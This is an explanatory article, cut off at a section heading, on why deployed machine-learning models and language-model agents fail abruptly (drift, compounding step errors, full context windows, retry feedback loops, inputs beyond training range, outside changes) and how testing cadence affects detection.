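# Sudden performance collapse after deployment, and how often deployed models should be tested

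## What sudden failure after deployment means

Machine-learning models learn patterns from past data and use them to sort, predict or write. A model's quality can change after people have begun to rely on it, even when nobody has altered it, because the world its inputs come from keeps changing. The change is sometimes too fast to plan for.

Two hypothetical models sort insurance claims, and each is right 95 percent of the time at launch. The first loses about one percentage point a month, so after a year it is right 83 percent of the time. Anyone with the first few monthly figures could have projected this decline and chosen a date to replace the model. The second stays at 95 percent for a year and then drops to 60 percent within a week. Its monthly figures were flat until the drop, so extrapolating from them would not have predicted it.

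The second pattern does occur. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) describe a neural network that predicted accurately for a year before it began to degrade, while ridge regression, a simpler statistical method, stayed accurate on the same data. They call this turn a breakage point, meaning the model age, load or date at which error begins to rise steeply after a period of good performance. Age is the time since the model was last trained on then-current data. Load is the amount of text or work the system has to handle at once, and it matters more for systems built on language models.

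### The model and what surrounds it

A deployed model is a trained model in real use, together with the software, prompts and data feeds it depends on. The definition is broad because a user who gets a wrong answer usually can't tell whether the model, the prompt or a broken feed caused it, and any of the three can change suddenly. Some documents define "model" more narrowly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "model" only for the part that predicts or generates, and "system" for the setup that combines models with interfaces, filters and other components.

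A language model takes in text and produces text, and on its own it answers one prompt and stops. A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and acting on their results. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open models, describes the process. The model receives instructions and a list of tools, then writes a request to use one, such as a file search. Software around the model runs the search, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the software ends the loop.

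That software is the harness, which supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and settings. Hugging Face also records a narrower sense, in which the harness is only the loop, and the instructions and tool descriptions are "scaffolding". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that connects them to the model. The wide sense of "harness" is more useful for explaining failures. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes testing an agent as testing the harness and the model together, so an agent's score can fall even if the model hasn't changed.

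An agent is limited by its model's context window, the largest amount of text the model can take in at once. The window is measured in tokens, the short pieces into which software cuts text before a model processes it. *You don't need long context* (2026) puts the usual size among leading models at about 256,000 tokens or more, while 16,000 to 50,000 are enough for an elaborate literary work. The usable part is often much smaller, so an agent's reasoning can get worse well before the window is full. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) distinguishes the hard limit from an "effective" window, past which the length of the text has already reduced the quality of the model's reasoning.

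### Kinds of drift

Drift is change over time in the inputs a model receives or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Zliobaite and colleagues, 2014) is the standard reference. If p(X, y) is the joint probability of input X and correct answer y, drift has occurred between times 0 and 1 when p₀(X, y) ≠ p₁(X, y).

The change can be in the inputs, p(X), or in the probability of an answer given the input, p(y|X). Gama and colleagues give the example of a program that picks out relevant property news for someone looking for a flat. If the news site gets a new editor, the style of the articles changes but the same articles remain relevant, so p(X) has changed. If the reader buys a home and starts to plan a holiday, the articles stay the same but the right answers change, so p(y|X) has changed. The second change is harder to notice. Cerqueira,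 Gomes and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* that a monitor can detect a change in the inputs without knowing any right answers, but detecting a change in p(y|X) typically takes labelled data, meaning inputs with known right answers. Those labels can arrive late, as when a lender that predicts bankruptcy within a year has to wait the year to find out whether it was right.

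Gama and colleagues also sort drift by its course over time:

- Abrupt drift switches from one state to another, as when a chemical plant replaces a sensor with one that has a different calibration.
- Incremental drift passes through many states in between, as when the old sensor slowly wears out.
- Gradual drift alternates between an old state and a new one, with the new one gaining ground. The reader above might turn to holiday homes but keep going back to flats for a while.
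- Recurring drift brings back an earlier state, as fashions do.

Gradual drift differs from incremental drift in that it involves only two states, both stable, and only their mixture changes. Everyday speech and parts of the technical literature use the two terms interchangeably. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) still uses this scheme for sorting drift, with the seasons as its example of recurrence. Real data often mixes several kinds of drift.

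*Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) defines drift as abrupt if the time between the end of one stable state and the start of the next is at most δ, a threshold that whoever studies the data must choose to suit the case. A stock market crash counts as abrupt, while a recession, which moves the same prices over a longer period, doesn't. Speed is separate from size, so an abrupt drift can be trivial. The paper also describes blips, in which a new state replaces the usual one very briefly. Its example is the Cyber Monday sale, when an online shop's figures look unlike those of any other day. A model that fails only on such a day can fail and recover between two scheduled tests.

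These terms all describe the data rather than the model's error. The error may stay flat during an abrupt drift that the model handles well, or rise steeply during a slow one.

### What people mean by "sudden"

When an operator reports that a model "suddenly" got worse, at least three different things could have happened. There may have been a step change, in which a single event, such as an update, caused the failure with no decline before it. The model may instead have declined continuously but quickly, over days or hours. Or it may have declined slowly while nobody was measuring its performance.

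The table illustrates the difficulty with invented scores for three services. Each operator tests once a quarter, in weeks 0, 13 and 26. The other rows show the scores weekly tests would have produced, without random variation and with some uneventful weeks omitted.

| Week | Step change | Steep decline | Slow decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (test) | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 13 (test) | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 16 | 90 | 90 | 87 |
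| 19 | 90 | 90 | 84 |
| 20 | 77 | 90 | 83 |
| 22 | 77 | 90 | 81 |
| 23 | 77 | 88 | 80 |
| 24 | 77 | 84 | 79 |
| 25 | 77 | 79 | 78 |
| 26 (test) | 77 | 77 | 77 |

All three operators have the same record of 90, 90 and 77. From that alone, each would conclude that the model had collapsed some time in the second quarter, and the third would be wrong. The harm to users, measured as points lost multiplied by the number of weeks, also differs: it is 91 for both the step change and the slow decline, but only 32 for the steep decline.

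The benefit of more frequent testing also differs among the histories. Weekly tests would have exposed the slow decline by about week 16, ten weeks before the quarterly test did. They would have given a little warning of the steep decline, with readings of 88 and 84 on the way down. No quality test could have detected the step change before week 20, because quality had not yet changed. More frequent tests would only have shortened the time users spent with the broken version.

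### Runs, sessions and months

"After deployment" covers several clocks, and a failure that is abrupt on one of them may be invisible on another.

The shortest timescale is a single agent run, in which the agent works on one task from start to finish. This may take minutes or hours. Instructions, tool results and the model's own earlier reasoning accumulate in the context window, which Hugging Face calls short-term memory. *You don't need long context* points out that they can grow toward the window's limit unless the harness trims them. On this timescale, age is measured in steps or tokens. Mistakes also compound, since later steps build on earlier ones.

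Some agents work across many sessions, keeping notes or files outside the context window and loading parts of them back when they seem relevant. Hugging Face calls this long-term memory. A wrong note saved on Monday may do no damage until the agent retrieves it on Thursday. Such an agent can get worse from one session to the next even if it starts each one with a nearly empty context window.

The longest timescale is the weeks or months that a service is deployed. Drift happens mostly on this timescale, as do new versions of the model, edits to the harness and changes to data feeds.

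A test schedule written in days or weeks fits the calendar clock but may miss the other two entirely. If every test task starts a fresh agent and ends after ten steps, the operator could run the tests every hour and never reach a breakage point at step 200.

### From onset to alarm

The remaining terms concern the order of events around a failure. Suppose an operator tests a service every 28 days:

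| Day | Event | Term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Test round, score 90 | |
| 28 | Test round, score 90 | |
| 37 | The inputs begin to change; the error doesn't | Start of drift |
| 41 | A monitor on the inputs raises an alarm | Early warning, 3 days ahead |
| 44 | The error begins to rise | Onset of the failure |
| 56 | Test round, score 77 | Detection, with a delay of 12 days |

Onset is when a failure begins. Detection is an alarm raised after onset, and the detection delay is the time between the two. An early warning is an alarm raised before onset. Change detection identifies that something has changed, but not whether the change is for better or worse. In tests of language models, the term usually refers to changed outputs, but the monitor on day 41 detects changed inputs. Without that monitor, the operator in this example learns of the failure on day 56.

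Whether an alarm is early or late depends on which event it is measured against. The one on day 41 comes four days after the drift and three days before the failure. Cerqueira and colleagues, who compare programs that detect drift, measure from the drift. They count an alarm as correct if it falls within a window that opens a set time before the drift starts and closes a set time after it ends. The window opens before the drift because an outside event may cause the drift and be detectable first. Alarms outside the window count as false, and a drift with no alarm inside its window counts as missed. Their average delay excludes missed drifts, so a detector that catches only one drift in ten, but catches it quickly, gets a very short average delay. They advise reading the delay together with the share of drifts caught.

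Evaluation cadence is how often the operator tests a deployed model and how many test tasks each round uses. The number of tasks matters because an agent can behave differently on each attempt. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75 percent of attempts, which will succeed three times in a row only about 42 percent of the time. One failure in a round of three is therefore weak evidence that anything has broken.

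Early warning is possible only if something measurable changes before the error does. One candidate comes from the study of tipping points, which are thresholds past which a system moves to a different state, often without returning when the cause is removed. Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they near such a threshold, which is called critical slowing down. There is no reason to expect this before a step change caused by a faulty update.

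Practitioners have not agreed on how often to test deployed models. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held three workshops on monitoring AI after deployment, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which reports the results, lists detecting degradation and drift among the barriers to monitoring, and how often to monitor among the open questions.

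Tests at fixed intervals can detect a failure that comes without a gradual decline in performance, but possibly with a delay. The failure has to last until the next round of tests, and the test tasks have to involve whatever has broken. Testing more often is not enough to detect the failure before it begins. For that, something has to change before the errors appear, and the tests have to measure it.

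## How a small or gradual change can cause an abrupt failure

Five mechanisms can turn a small or gradual change into an abrupt failure: errors compound over a long task, a resource runs out, errors cause more errors, inputs move beyond the range of the training data, or somebody changes a component the model depends on. Real failures often combine these mechanisms, but it is useful to distinguish them because they leave different traces in a performance record, and only some should produce a measurable change before the errors appear.

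### Errors that compound

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent must get all of them right, and each step succeeds with probability p whatever happened before it. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and the chance of completing the whole task is

P = pⁿ.

If a task has 100 independent steps that must all succeed, a per-step success rate of p = 0.999 gives a task success rate of P = 0.90, while p = 0.99 gives 0.37 and p = 0.97 gives 0.05. A drop in per-step accuracy from 99.9 to 97 percent may seem minor to someone who spot-checks single steps, but it reduces the share of tasks that succeed from nine in ten to one in twenty.

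The formula magnifies a decline, but it doesn't alone produce a long good period followed by a collapse. The invented figures below are for tasks of 100 steps. In both cases the error rate per step rises from 0.01 to 2.56 percent over eight months, but in one it doubles every month and in the other it rises by the same amount every month.

| Month | Step error, doubling | Tasks completed | Step error, rising evenly | Tasks completed |
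|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 99% | 0.01% | 99% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 96% | 0.65% | 52% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 85% | 1.29% | 27% |
| 6 | 0.64% | 53% | 1.92% | 14% |
| 8 | 2.56% | 7% | 2.56% | 7% |

When the step error rises evenly, performance falls fastest at the start. Only the doubling error produces something like a breaking point. So if measured performance stays flat and then collapses, either the step error was accelerating or another mechanism was involved.

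The step error rate is also the natural early warning sign. In the case where it doubles every month, it has risen sixteenfold by month 4, when the completion rate is still 85 percent. A round of fifty test tasks contains 5,000 steps, so an operator who checked every step would expect about eight errors that month, compared with one error in every two rounds at launch.

### Whether steps fail independently

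The formula assumes that steps fail independently, and the evidence on this is mixed. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, gave them 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, and measured each task's length by how long it takes a person. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant chance of failure per minute of task length fitted the results reasonably well. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of all one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks, because doubling the length squares the success rate.

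Ord has since abandoned this model. Gus Hamilton reanalysed the data with the formula exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ), where t is the length of the task, λ sets the time scale and k = 1 means a constant failure rate. Every agent's k was below 1, at about 0.6. This convinced Ord that the failure rate falls as a task proceeds (*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, February 2026). With k = 0.6, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes 35 percent of two-hour tasks, compared with 25 percent under a constant failure rate. But agents may not become more reliable as they work. Ord had already pointed out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern even if the failure rate is constant within each task. Agents tend to fail the hard tasks early, so the runs that continue are mostly on easy ones.

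*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested independence more directly by having 19 models work through chains of dependent jobs on simulated web services, and also run every job by itself. Multiplying the single-job success rates predicted that 41 percent of 20-job chains would pass, but 74 percent did. Some of the gap comes from the grading, which checks only the last answer and the earlier results it depends on. The rest probably comes from correlation between jobs, since a model that does well at the start of a chain tends to do well on the remainder. Correlation raises the average success rate. If half of all 100-step tasks have a per-step success rate of p = 1 and the other half p = 0.98, the mean p is 0.99, but 57 percent of tasks succeed, compared with 37 percent if every task had p = 0.99.

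Other results are worse than the formula predicts. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine older models and found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last. A curve of the form pⁿ fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, strong models stayed near perfect up to some critical length and then failed. In one task, Qwen2.5-72B, one of the nine, had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. It succeeded every time with 2 or 4 links and 87 percent of the time with 8. If steps failed independently, it would have succeeded 76 percent of the time (0.87²) with 16 links, but it succeeded only 13 percent of the time.

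*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls independent compounding a "useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", and adds that runs often either go well or derail completely instead. For monitoring, the delay between a mistake and its consequences may be more useful to know about. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median fault occurred 18 percent of the way through a run, and the median delay before it became visible was 67 percent of the run's length. In 72 percent of the failures, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed, so a check on intermediate steps could have raised an alarm before the outcome was settled.

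### All-or-nothing scores

An older debate, about models that improve abruptly, also involves multiplied probabilities. Around 2022, researchers reported that larger language models suddenly acquired abilities that smaller ones lacked, such as adding four-digit numbers. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the choice of score had created most of these jumps. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts as correct only when all L tokens are right, accuracy is roughly pᴸ. The number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p), so a score that counts them changes linearly with p. The paper conceded that tokens aren't really independent, but the approximation matched the published curves.

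Rescoring the arithmetic answers of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by the number of wrong tokens turned a sudden jump in performance into a smooth rise. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92 percent of the claimed jumps appeared under just two scores. One requires an exact match, and the other gives full marks or none on multiple-choice questions.

A harsh score can explain many sudden jumps in performance, but later work suggests that it doesn't explain all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice exams with continuous measures and still found that performance rose sharply only once the model's training error had fallen below a threshold. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists discontinuities that remain when the score is changed, including training runs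 that differ only in their random starting values but end in two distinct groups. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

The same effect occurs in reverse when a deployed model declines. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a pass-or-fail test as measuring only the probability that Z exceeds τ, where Z is the underlying quality and τ is the pass mark. Suppose answers have an average quality of 78 points with a standard deviation of 2, the pass mark is 70, and the average falls by one point a month. After three months, more than 99 percent of answers still pass, but between months 6 and 10 the pass rate falls from 84 to 16 percent. The steady decline produces a breakage point, which an operator who plotted the average quality would have seen coming from the first month.

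The collapse is still real. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number fails even if every other digit is right. The pass rate measures the harm to users, but the finer score is more useful for warning of a collapse.

### Limits that fill up

A resource with a fixed capacity may have no effect on performance until it is full. Suppose an agent's harness loads all its saved notes at the start of each session. The notes grow by 1,500 tokens a day, the instructions and the day's work take 50,000, and the context window holds 200,000, so the window is full after 100 days. From then on, the harness has to reject the job, or cut or summarise some of the text. If it cuts the oldest text, the agent may lose its original instructions.

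*The Horizon Gap* explains that summarising text according to its relevance to the current task can remove a safety rule that hasn't come up for a long time. The agent then works normally until it meets the one situation the rule covers.

In the simplest case, the score stays flat until the system passes a limit, then drops. In one experiment, an agent's score stayed flat for 100 days and dropped the next day, when its memory outgrew its context window. The drop would be less abrupt if the effective window were smaller. Some limits aren't listed in any specification. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) found a limit on how many changing facts an agent could track. On a puzzle task, one model's success went from perfect with 5 items to zero with 20.

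Failures are easiest to forecast when they come from reaching a known limit. The time left is the unused capacity divided by the daily growth, so the operator only needs to measure how full the resource is. A single very long document can still use up the remaining space at once. Quality tests that start with an empty memory will pass both before and after the failure, because only the copy of the agent that has been running since launch fails. Restarting that copy may fix the problem, but if nobody removes the cause, the failure will recur and the record will show a saw-tooth pattern.

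### Errors that cause more errors

If each error causes g further errors on average, one initial error leads to a total of 1 + g + g² + … errors, which equals 1/(1 − g) when g is below 1. The total is 2 errors for g = 0.5, 10 for g = 0.9 and 100 for g = 0.99. At g = 1 the sum is infinite, and errors continue until something else stops them. An agent can enter such a loop by reasoning from its own mistakes, and researchers have measured this effect. Engineers have the longest experience with such loops in overloaded computer services.

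*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes a type of breakdown in which a trigger, such as a burst of traffic, overloads a service and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the example of a service that can handle 300 requests a second and normally receives 280. A short disruption delays the answers beyond the clients' time limit, so every client sends its request again and the load rises to 560. After the disruption ends, the service is still overloaded, so its answers are still late and the clients keep retrying.

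Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, worked out when a service is safe from this. If feedback can multiply the load by at most w_L and divide the capacity by at most w_C, the service always recovers as long as its normal load is below

C_stable = C_norm / (w_L × w_C),

where C_norm is its normal capacity. With one retry per request and no loss of capacity, the service above is safe below 150 requests a second. At 280 it is vulnerable: it may run well for years, until a disruption is large or long enough to start the loop.

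Operators accept this risk because spare capacity costs money. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache, a store of recent answers, handling 90 percent of requests, the service can handle 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle. Its answers time out, so the cache can't refill.

They found 22 such failures at 11 organisations, mostly in public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of them, and outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours. Public reports favour severe cases, so these durations are weak evidence about loops that engineers broke early. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) argues that overload may be only a symptom, not the cause as the usual account holds. A faulty interaction between components can also make the number of active servers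 swing up and down.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, reproduced the retry loop in software that runs language models. They sent three open models requests at 60 percent of capacity, with a 107-second burst at 2.7 times capacity. Clients gave up after 120 seconds and retried up to three times. If every request is attempted four times, a load of 60 percent of capacity becomes 240 percent. None of the requests that arrived in the 12 minutes after the burst got an answer. With retries switched off, all three models recovered within 12 minutes of the burst.

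The outcome depended on the size of the burst. A burst that left 54 seconds' worth of backlog did no lasting harm even with retries, while one that left 182 seconds' worth, more than the clients would wait, started the loop. At 107 seconds, close to the limit, two models recovered and one did not, in a single run each. The tests cover only one version of the software on one type of chip, with artificial requests, but they show that a language-model service can go from full delivery to none within minutes even though nobody has changed the model. A quality test on a separate, idle copy would not have detected the problem.

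Feedback can give warning of a collapse when g rises gradually towards 1, because disturbances then take longer and longer to die out. Dynamical systems research calls this critical slowing down. It can precede even a discontinuous collapse. *Entropy Collapse* (Truong and Truong, 2025) proves that collapse is discontinuous under strong feedback, such as when a model repeatedly retrains on its own output, and concludes that it comes without warning, but the paper's own stability condition suggests otherwise. In its model, a small disturbance is multiplied by (1 − β)α each round, where α is the strength of the feedback and β is the share of fresh data, and the collapse comes when this factor reaches 1. With β = 0.003, a disturbance halves in about 6 rounds at α = 0.9, but takes about 230 at α = 1.0, just below the threshold.

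A large shock can cause a failure without a gradual approach to a threshold. In Zhang and Wang's tests, the normal load never changed, so nothing slowed down beforehand. Operators can't use a service's past performance to predict when the next burst will come, but they can find out how big a burst the service would survive. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing formulas, simulations and emulated services to map the conditions under which a service is vulnerable.

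The measurements also have to include all the work the system has taken on. A standard counter in the software that Zhang and Wang tested records a request's text only when the first word of the answer appears. When there were retries and cancelled requests, it missed between a fifth and two thirds of the text the system had taken on, so an operator relying on it would have underestimated the load at the worst moment.

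### Inputs beyond the training data

A model can fit its training data well and still have learned nothing reliable about inputs outside that data. Its predictions there depend largely on how it is built. Suppose a power company forecasts demand from the day's temperature, using a model whose training data stop at 30 °C. Actual demand rises by 2 units per degree until 35 °C, then levels off because every air conditioner is running at full power.

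| Temperature | Actual demand | Straight-line model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 °C | 116 | 116 | 116 |
| 32 °C | 124 | 124 | 120 |
| 35 °C | 130 | 130 | 120 |
| 40 °C | 130 | 140 | 120 |

A decision tree sorts inputs into groups with yes-or-no questions and predicts the average of the training examples in each group. Every day hotter than 30 °C falls into its last group, so its forecast stays at 120. The straight-line model continues its trend, which works until the real relation stops being straight. Its error then grows with every degree. Many neural networks also continue along straight lines far from their data, but the slopes depend on details of training that tests inside the range would not reveal. Two networks with equal scores up to 30 °C can disagree widely at 40 °C. This could be one reason the neural network that Vela and colleagues describe broke down while ridge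 regression, a straight-line method, did not.

The failure looks abrupt when many inputs cross the edge of the training range together, as in the first heatwave of a warming decade. Errors on the hottest days rise first, and the overall average rises once there are enough such days. If inputs drift outwards gradually, counting those outside the training range should give early warning. However, the monitor has to record the relevant feature, and a combination of values can be new even if each value is familiar. The operator of a large language model usually doesn't know what the training data contained, so they can't tell which inputs fall outside its range.

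### Changes from outside

Suppose a supplier causes a step change by switching the dates in a data feed from day-month to month-day order. Of the 365 dates in a year, 221 will have an impossible month, and the software will probably reject them. Another 132 are valid but wrong (3 April becomes 4 March, for example), and the model processes them without raising an error. Only the 12 dates on which the day and month are the same number are still read correctly. Measured performance drops on the day of the switch and stays at the lower level until somebody repairs the feed.

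The change may come from a company the operator does not control. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the 58 failed runs in one hand-built test set ended because the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge. The harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written, so the crash could be mistaken for an ordinary wrong answer. Wan and colleagues had to exclude one model from their ranking because a provider's safety filter blocked 87.8 percent of its runs; the model passed 90.9 percent of the rest. If such a filter had been introduced overnight, and the blocked runs were no harder than the others, the success rate would have dropped from about 91 to 11 percent with no change to the model.

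Updates have broken real language-model services in similar ways. They can also set off the other mechanisms. For example, a longer prompt can fill the remaining context window, or slower code can push a vulnerable service into a retry loop. Faulty releases, faulty configuration changes and hidden software bugs made up about 45 percent of the triggers in Huang and colleagues' collection.

The operator may know of such a change in advance from a release schedule or a supplier's notice, and a record of versions and data formats shows when it happened.

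### Where to look for a warning

The last two columns of the table follow from how each mechanism works. They do not show whether anyone can distinguish the signal from ordinary noise in time to act. Feedback has two rows because a slow approach and a sudden shock differ in those columns.

| Mechanism | Trace in the performance record | Should a precursor exist? | Quantity that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
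| Compounding errors | Long tasks fail while short ones barely change | Yes, if the step error rises gradually | Error rate per step; success by task length |
| Hard limit | Flat, then a sheer drop; often cured by a restart | Yes, if the resource fills gradually | Share of capacity in use and its daily growth |
| Feedback, growing slowly | Dips that last longer each time, then a collapse that outlasts its cause | Yes | Recovery time after small disturbances; further errors or retries per error |
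| Feedback, after a large shock | Flat, then a collapse that continues after the shock | Not for the date, but vulnerability is measurable | Normal load against C_stable; backlog against the clients' time limit |
| Inputs beyond the training data | Errors on unusual inputs first, in the average later | Yes, if inputs drift gradually and the monitor records the relevant feature | Share of inputs outside the training range |
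| Change from outside | A vertical step, then a new level | Not in past performance | Release schedules and notices beforehand; versions and data formats afterwards |

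## Conventional prediction models: simulated deployments and field records

Much of the evidence on how models age comes from conventional prediction models, which learn from past records to predict one thing, such as tomorrow's temperature or whether a patient will die in intensive care. Researchers can study them without waiting years, by training a model on archived records from before some date and testing it on later ones. Such a simulated deployment shows how accurate the model would have been, but not how its users would have reacted. Records of models in live use are rarer.

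### Twenty thousand simulated deployments

Vela and colleagues found their breakage points by simulation, to learn how models age when the data don't change dramatically. They collected 32 datasets: departure delays at 15 US airports, closing prices of 11 stocks, examination delays at 4 outpatient clinics, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. They paired each dataset with four kinds of model, for 128 pairs. The models were ridge regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees), gradient boosting (which adds trees one at a time to correct the remaining error) and a neural network. Every model had to predict well at the start, with an R² (the share of the target's variation that the model accounts for) between 0.7 and 0.9.

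For each simulation they picked a random deployment date t₀ and a random model age dT. They trained a model on the year of data that ended at t₀, measured its mean squared error (MSE) at that point, and measured it again on data from dT days later. The ratio of the two is the relative error:

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀).

A value of 1 means the model's squared error is the same as when it was new, and a value of 2 means it has doubled. The paper reports 20,000 simulations but does not make clear whether that is the number per pair or the total. Each simulation is one dot on a chart of error against age, with curves showing the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles.

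They found degradation in 91 percent of the pairs, or about 116 of the 128. On some charts the error rose no faster than a straight line and occasionally fell. On the charts they call explosive, the error stayed near 1 for a long time and then climbed steeply. One of these shows the neural network for predicting Basel's weather, which worked past its first year and then broke down, unlike the ridge regression model for Basel's weather.

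Two other patterns can mislead an operator who tracks only a single average. In some pairs, the median error hardly moved while the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles widened, so the typical model still did well but the worse ones got much worse. In others, the error rose and fell once a year, even for airports and clinics whose data showed no visible seasons. This yearly cycle was stronger, with higher peaks, for a neural network trained on three months of weather data than for one trained on a full year. An operator who launched such a model when its error was seasonally low could mistake the first seasonal rise for a collapse.

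### What the 91 percent figure counts

Companies that sell monitoring software have used the figure in headlines, such as NannyML's *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time* (2023) and Fiddler AI's *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time*. Both headlines generalize a result about 128 chosen pairs to machine learning as a whole. Reading the figure as the share of models that collapse would be a worse mistake, because it covers every kind of degradation, including slow decline. Vela and colleagues point to three charts as examples of abrupt escalation but don't say how many of the others look like them, so the paper doesn't show how common breakage points are.

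The paper also does not say how much error had to rise to count as degradation. The number of models found to degrade depends heavily on that criterion. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag), for example, counts a prediction task as having changed only if the old model is no longer the best one available for it. By that test, a model has not gone out of date if its error has grown because the task itself has become harder.

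The relative error also doesn't show how good a model still is. Vela and colleagues treat a model as accurate while its relative error is below 2, meaning its squared error has not yet doubled. If the target varies as much as before, a model that starts with an R² of 0.9 still has 0.8 when its relative error reaches 2, which would have been good enough to enter the study. A model that starts at 0.7 has fallen to 0.4 at the same relative error.

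The charts also don't follow any single model over time, because each dot is a separately trained model that was tested once. Suppose every model's relative error jumps from 1 to 3 at some age, and these ages are spread evenly between 6 and 18 months. The median curve would stay at 1 until month 12 and then jump to 3. Models would seem to break at one year, but a quarter of them would have broken by month 9 and another quarter would last beyond month 15. The chart can show that models of this kind tend to break abruptly, but an operator couldn't use it to predict when a particular deployed model will fail.

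Finally, the study left out every dataset whose target changed abruptly. This was reasonable, because the aim was to learn whether models fail without an obvious upheaval, but it means that the study can't show how often abrupt changes break models. The paper describes screening only the target, so an input may still have shifted. When Vela and colleagues write that no particular change in the data explains the breakage point, their main evidence is that ridge regression kept working. That rules out a change that would have broken any model, but not one that only the neural network was sensitive to, such as an input that moved beyond the range of the training year.

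### Simulations with other data

Later studies confirm that the choice of method affects how much performance a model loses, sometimes more than the passage of time does. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) trained clinical models on data from the Mass General Brigham hospitals and tested them on patients at Duke, comparing each model with a "newborn" one tested on data from the year of its training. After two years, a model trained on a single year of data had lost 11.5 percent of its performance, while the paper's own method had lost only 2.64 percent. One older method lost 5.67 percent in two years and 24.8 percent in eight, a nearly steady rate of about 3 points a year. Another lost only 1.77 percent in eight years, but it started with the lowest worst-case accuracy, and a weak model can decline less because it has less performance to lose.

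Performance can also recover after a decline. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024) found that malware detectors trained on data from July and early August caught only 60 to 75 percent of malicious files in October, while those trained in September caught more than 95 percent. By the end of November, even old detectors were catching more than 80 percent again on one of the two datasets, presumably because some older kinds of malware had returned. A line fitted to the October results would have wrongly predicted total failure.

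Averages over many models can also hide an abrupt failure. *Drift Happens* (2026) compares neural networks on dated yearbook photographs by means of a "forgetting curve",

F(ℓ) = meanᵢ M(i, i+ℓ),

where M(i, i+ℓ) is the accuracy, ℓ periods later, of a model trained on data up to period i. The averaging serves a purpose, since it cancels out periods that are hard for every model. But suppose that ten models, trained in periods 0 to 9, all drop from 95 to 75 percent in period 10 because of some event. At a lag of one period, only the newest model has reached the event, and the average is 93. At a lag of two it is 91, and at a lag of ten it is 75. Ten sheer drops on the same date turn into a straight line.

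Seeing abrupt failures requires following single models through time. Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues (2025) did this in *Prepared for the Unknown* at the Dutch bank ING, which forecasts how much processor time and memory its servers will need over the next two weeks. They used 16 series from February to November 2023, tracking processor use and memory separately on each of eight machines. They trained a model for each series on the first eight weeks, tuned it on the next two and then left it unchanged. They measured performance by dividing the forecast's average error by the average change from one hour to the next.

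They conclude that the error stayed roughly level in most cases, with no general decline in accuracy, but their results for the individual series are more mixed. Six of the eight processor forecasts held steady, while memory forecasts got gradually worse on five machines. The remaining five series had sudden jumps in error, several of which reversed. On machine 3, the processor forecast was badly wrong in the first weeks, then recovered by itself when the load returned to its old pattern. On machine 5, the processor and memory forecasts both got worse between weeks 20 and 25, which suggests that something happened to the machine rather than to either model.

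Sixteen series from one bank are too few to estimate a general rate, but they are real records, and they include jumps that began and ended between two monthly retrainings. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues also tried retraining only when a program detected a change in the data. This reduced retraining by between half and two thirds, and for 15 of the 16 series the error stayed within 7 percent of the error with monthly retraining. The exception was memory on machine 3, where the error was 19 percent higher. The detector stops working for a while after each alarm to collect new reference data, so it missed some of that machine's frequent, brief changes in load.

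*LAVA* (2024) describes a model in live use that predicts how long virtual machines in a data centre will run. Its accuracy was stable for several months after deployment, though its engineers retrain it about once a month to keep accuracy high. They attribute the decline in accuracy to new kinds of work and gradual changes in existing kinds, and they saw matching gradual shifts in the production data.

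### When a hospital changes its records

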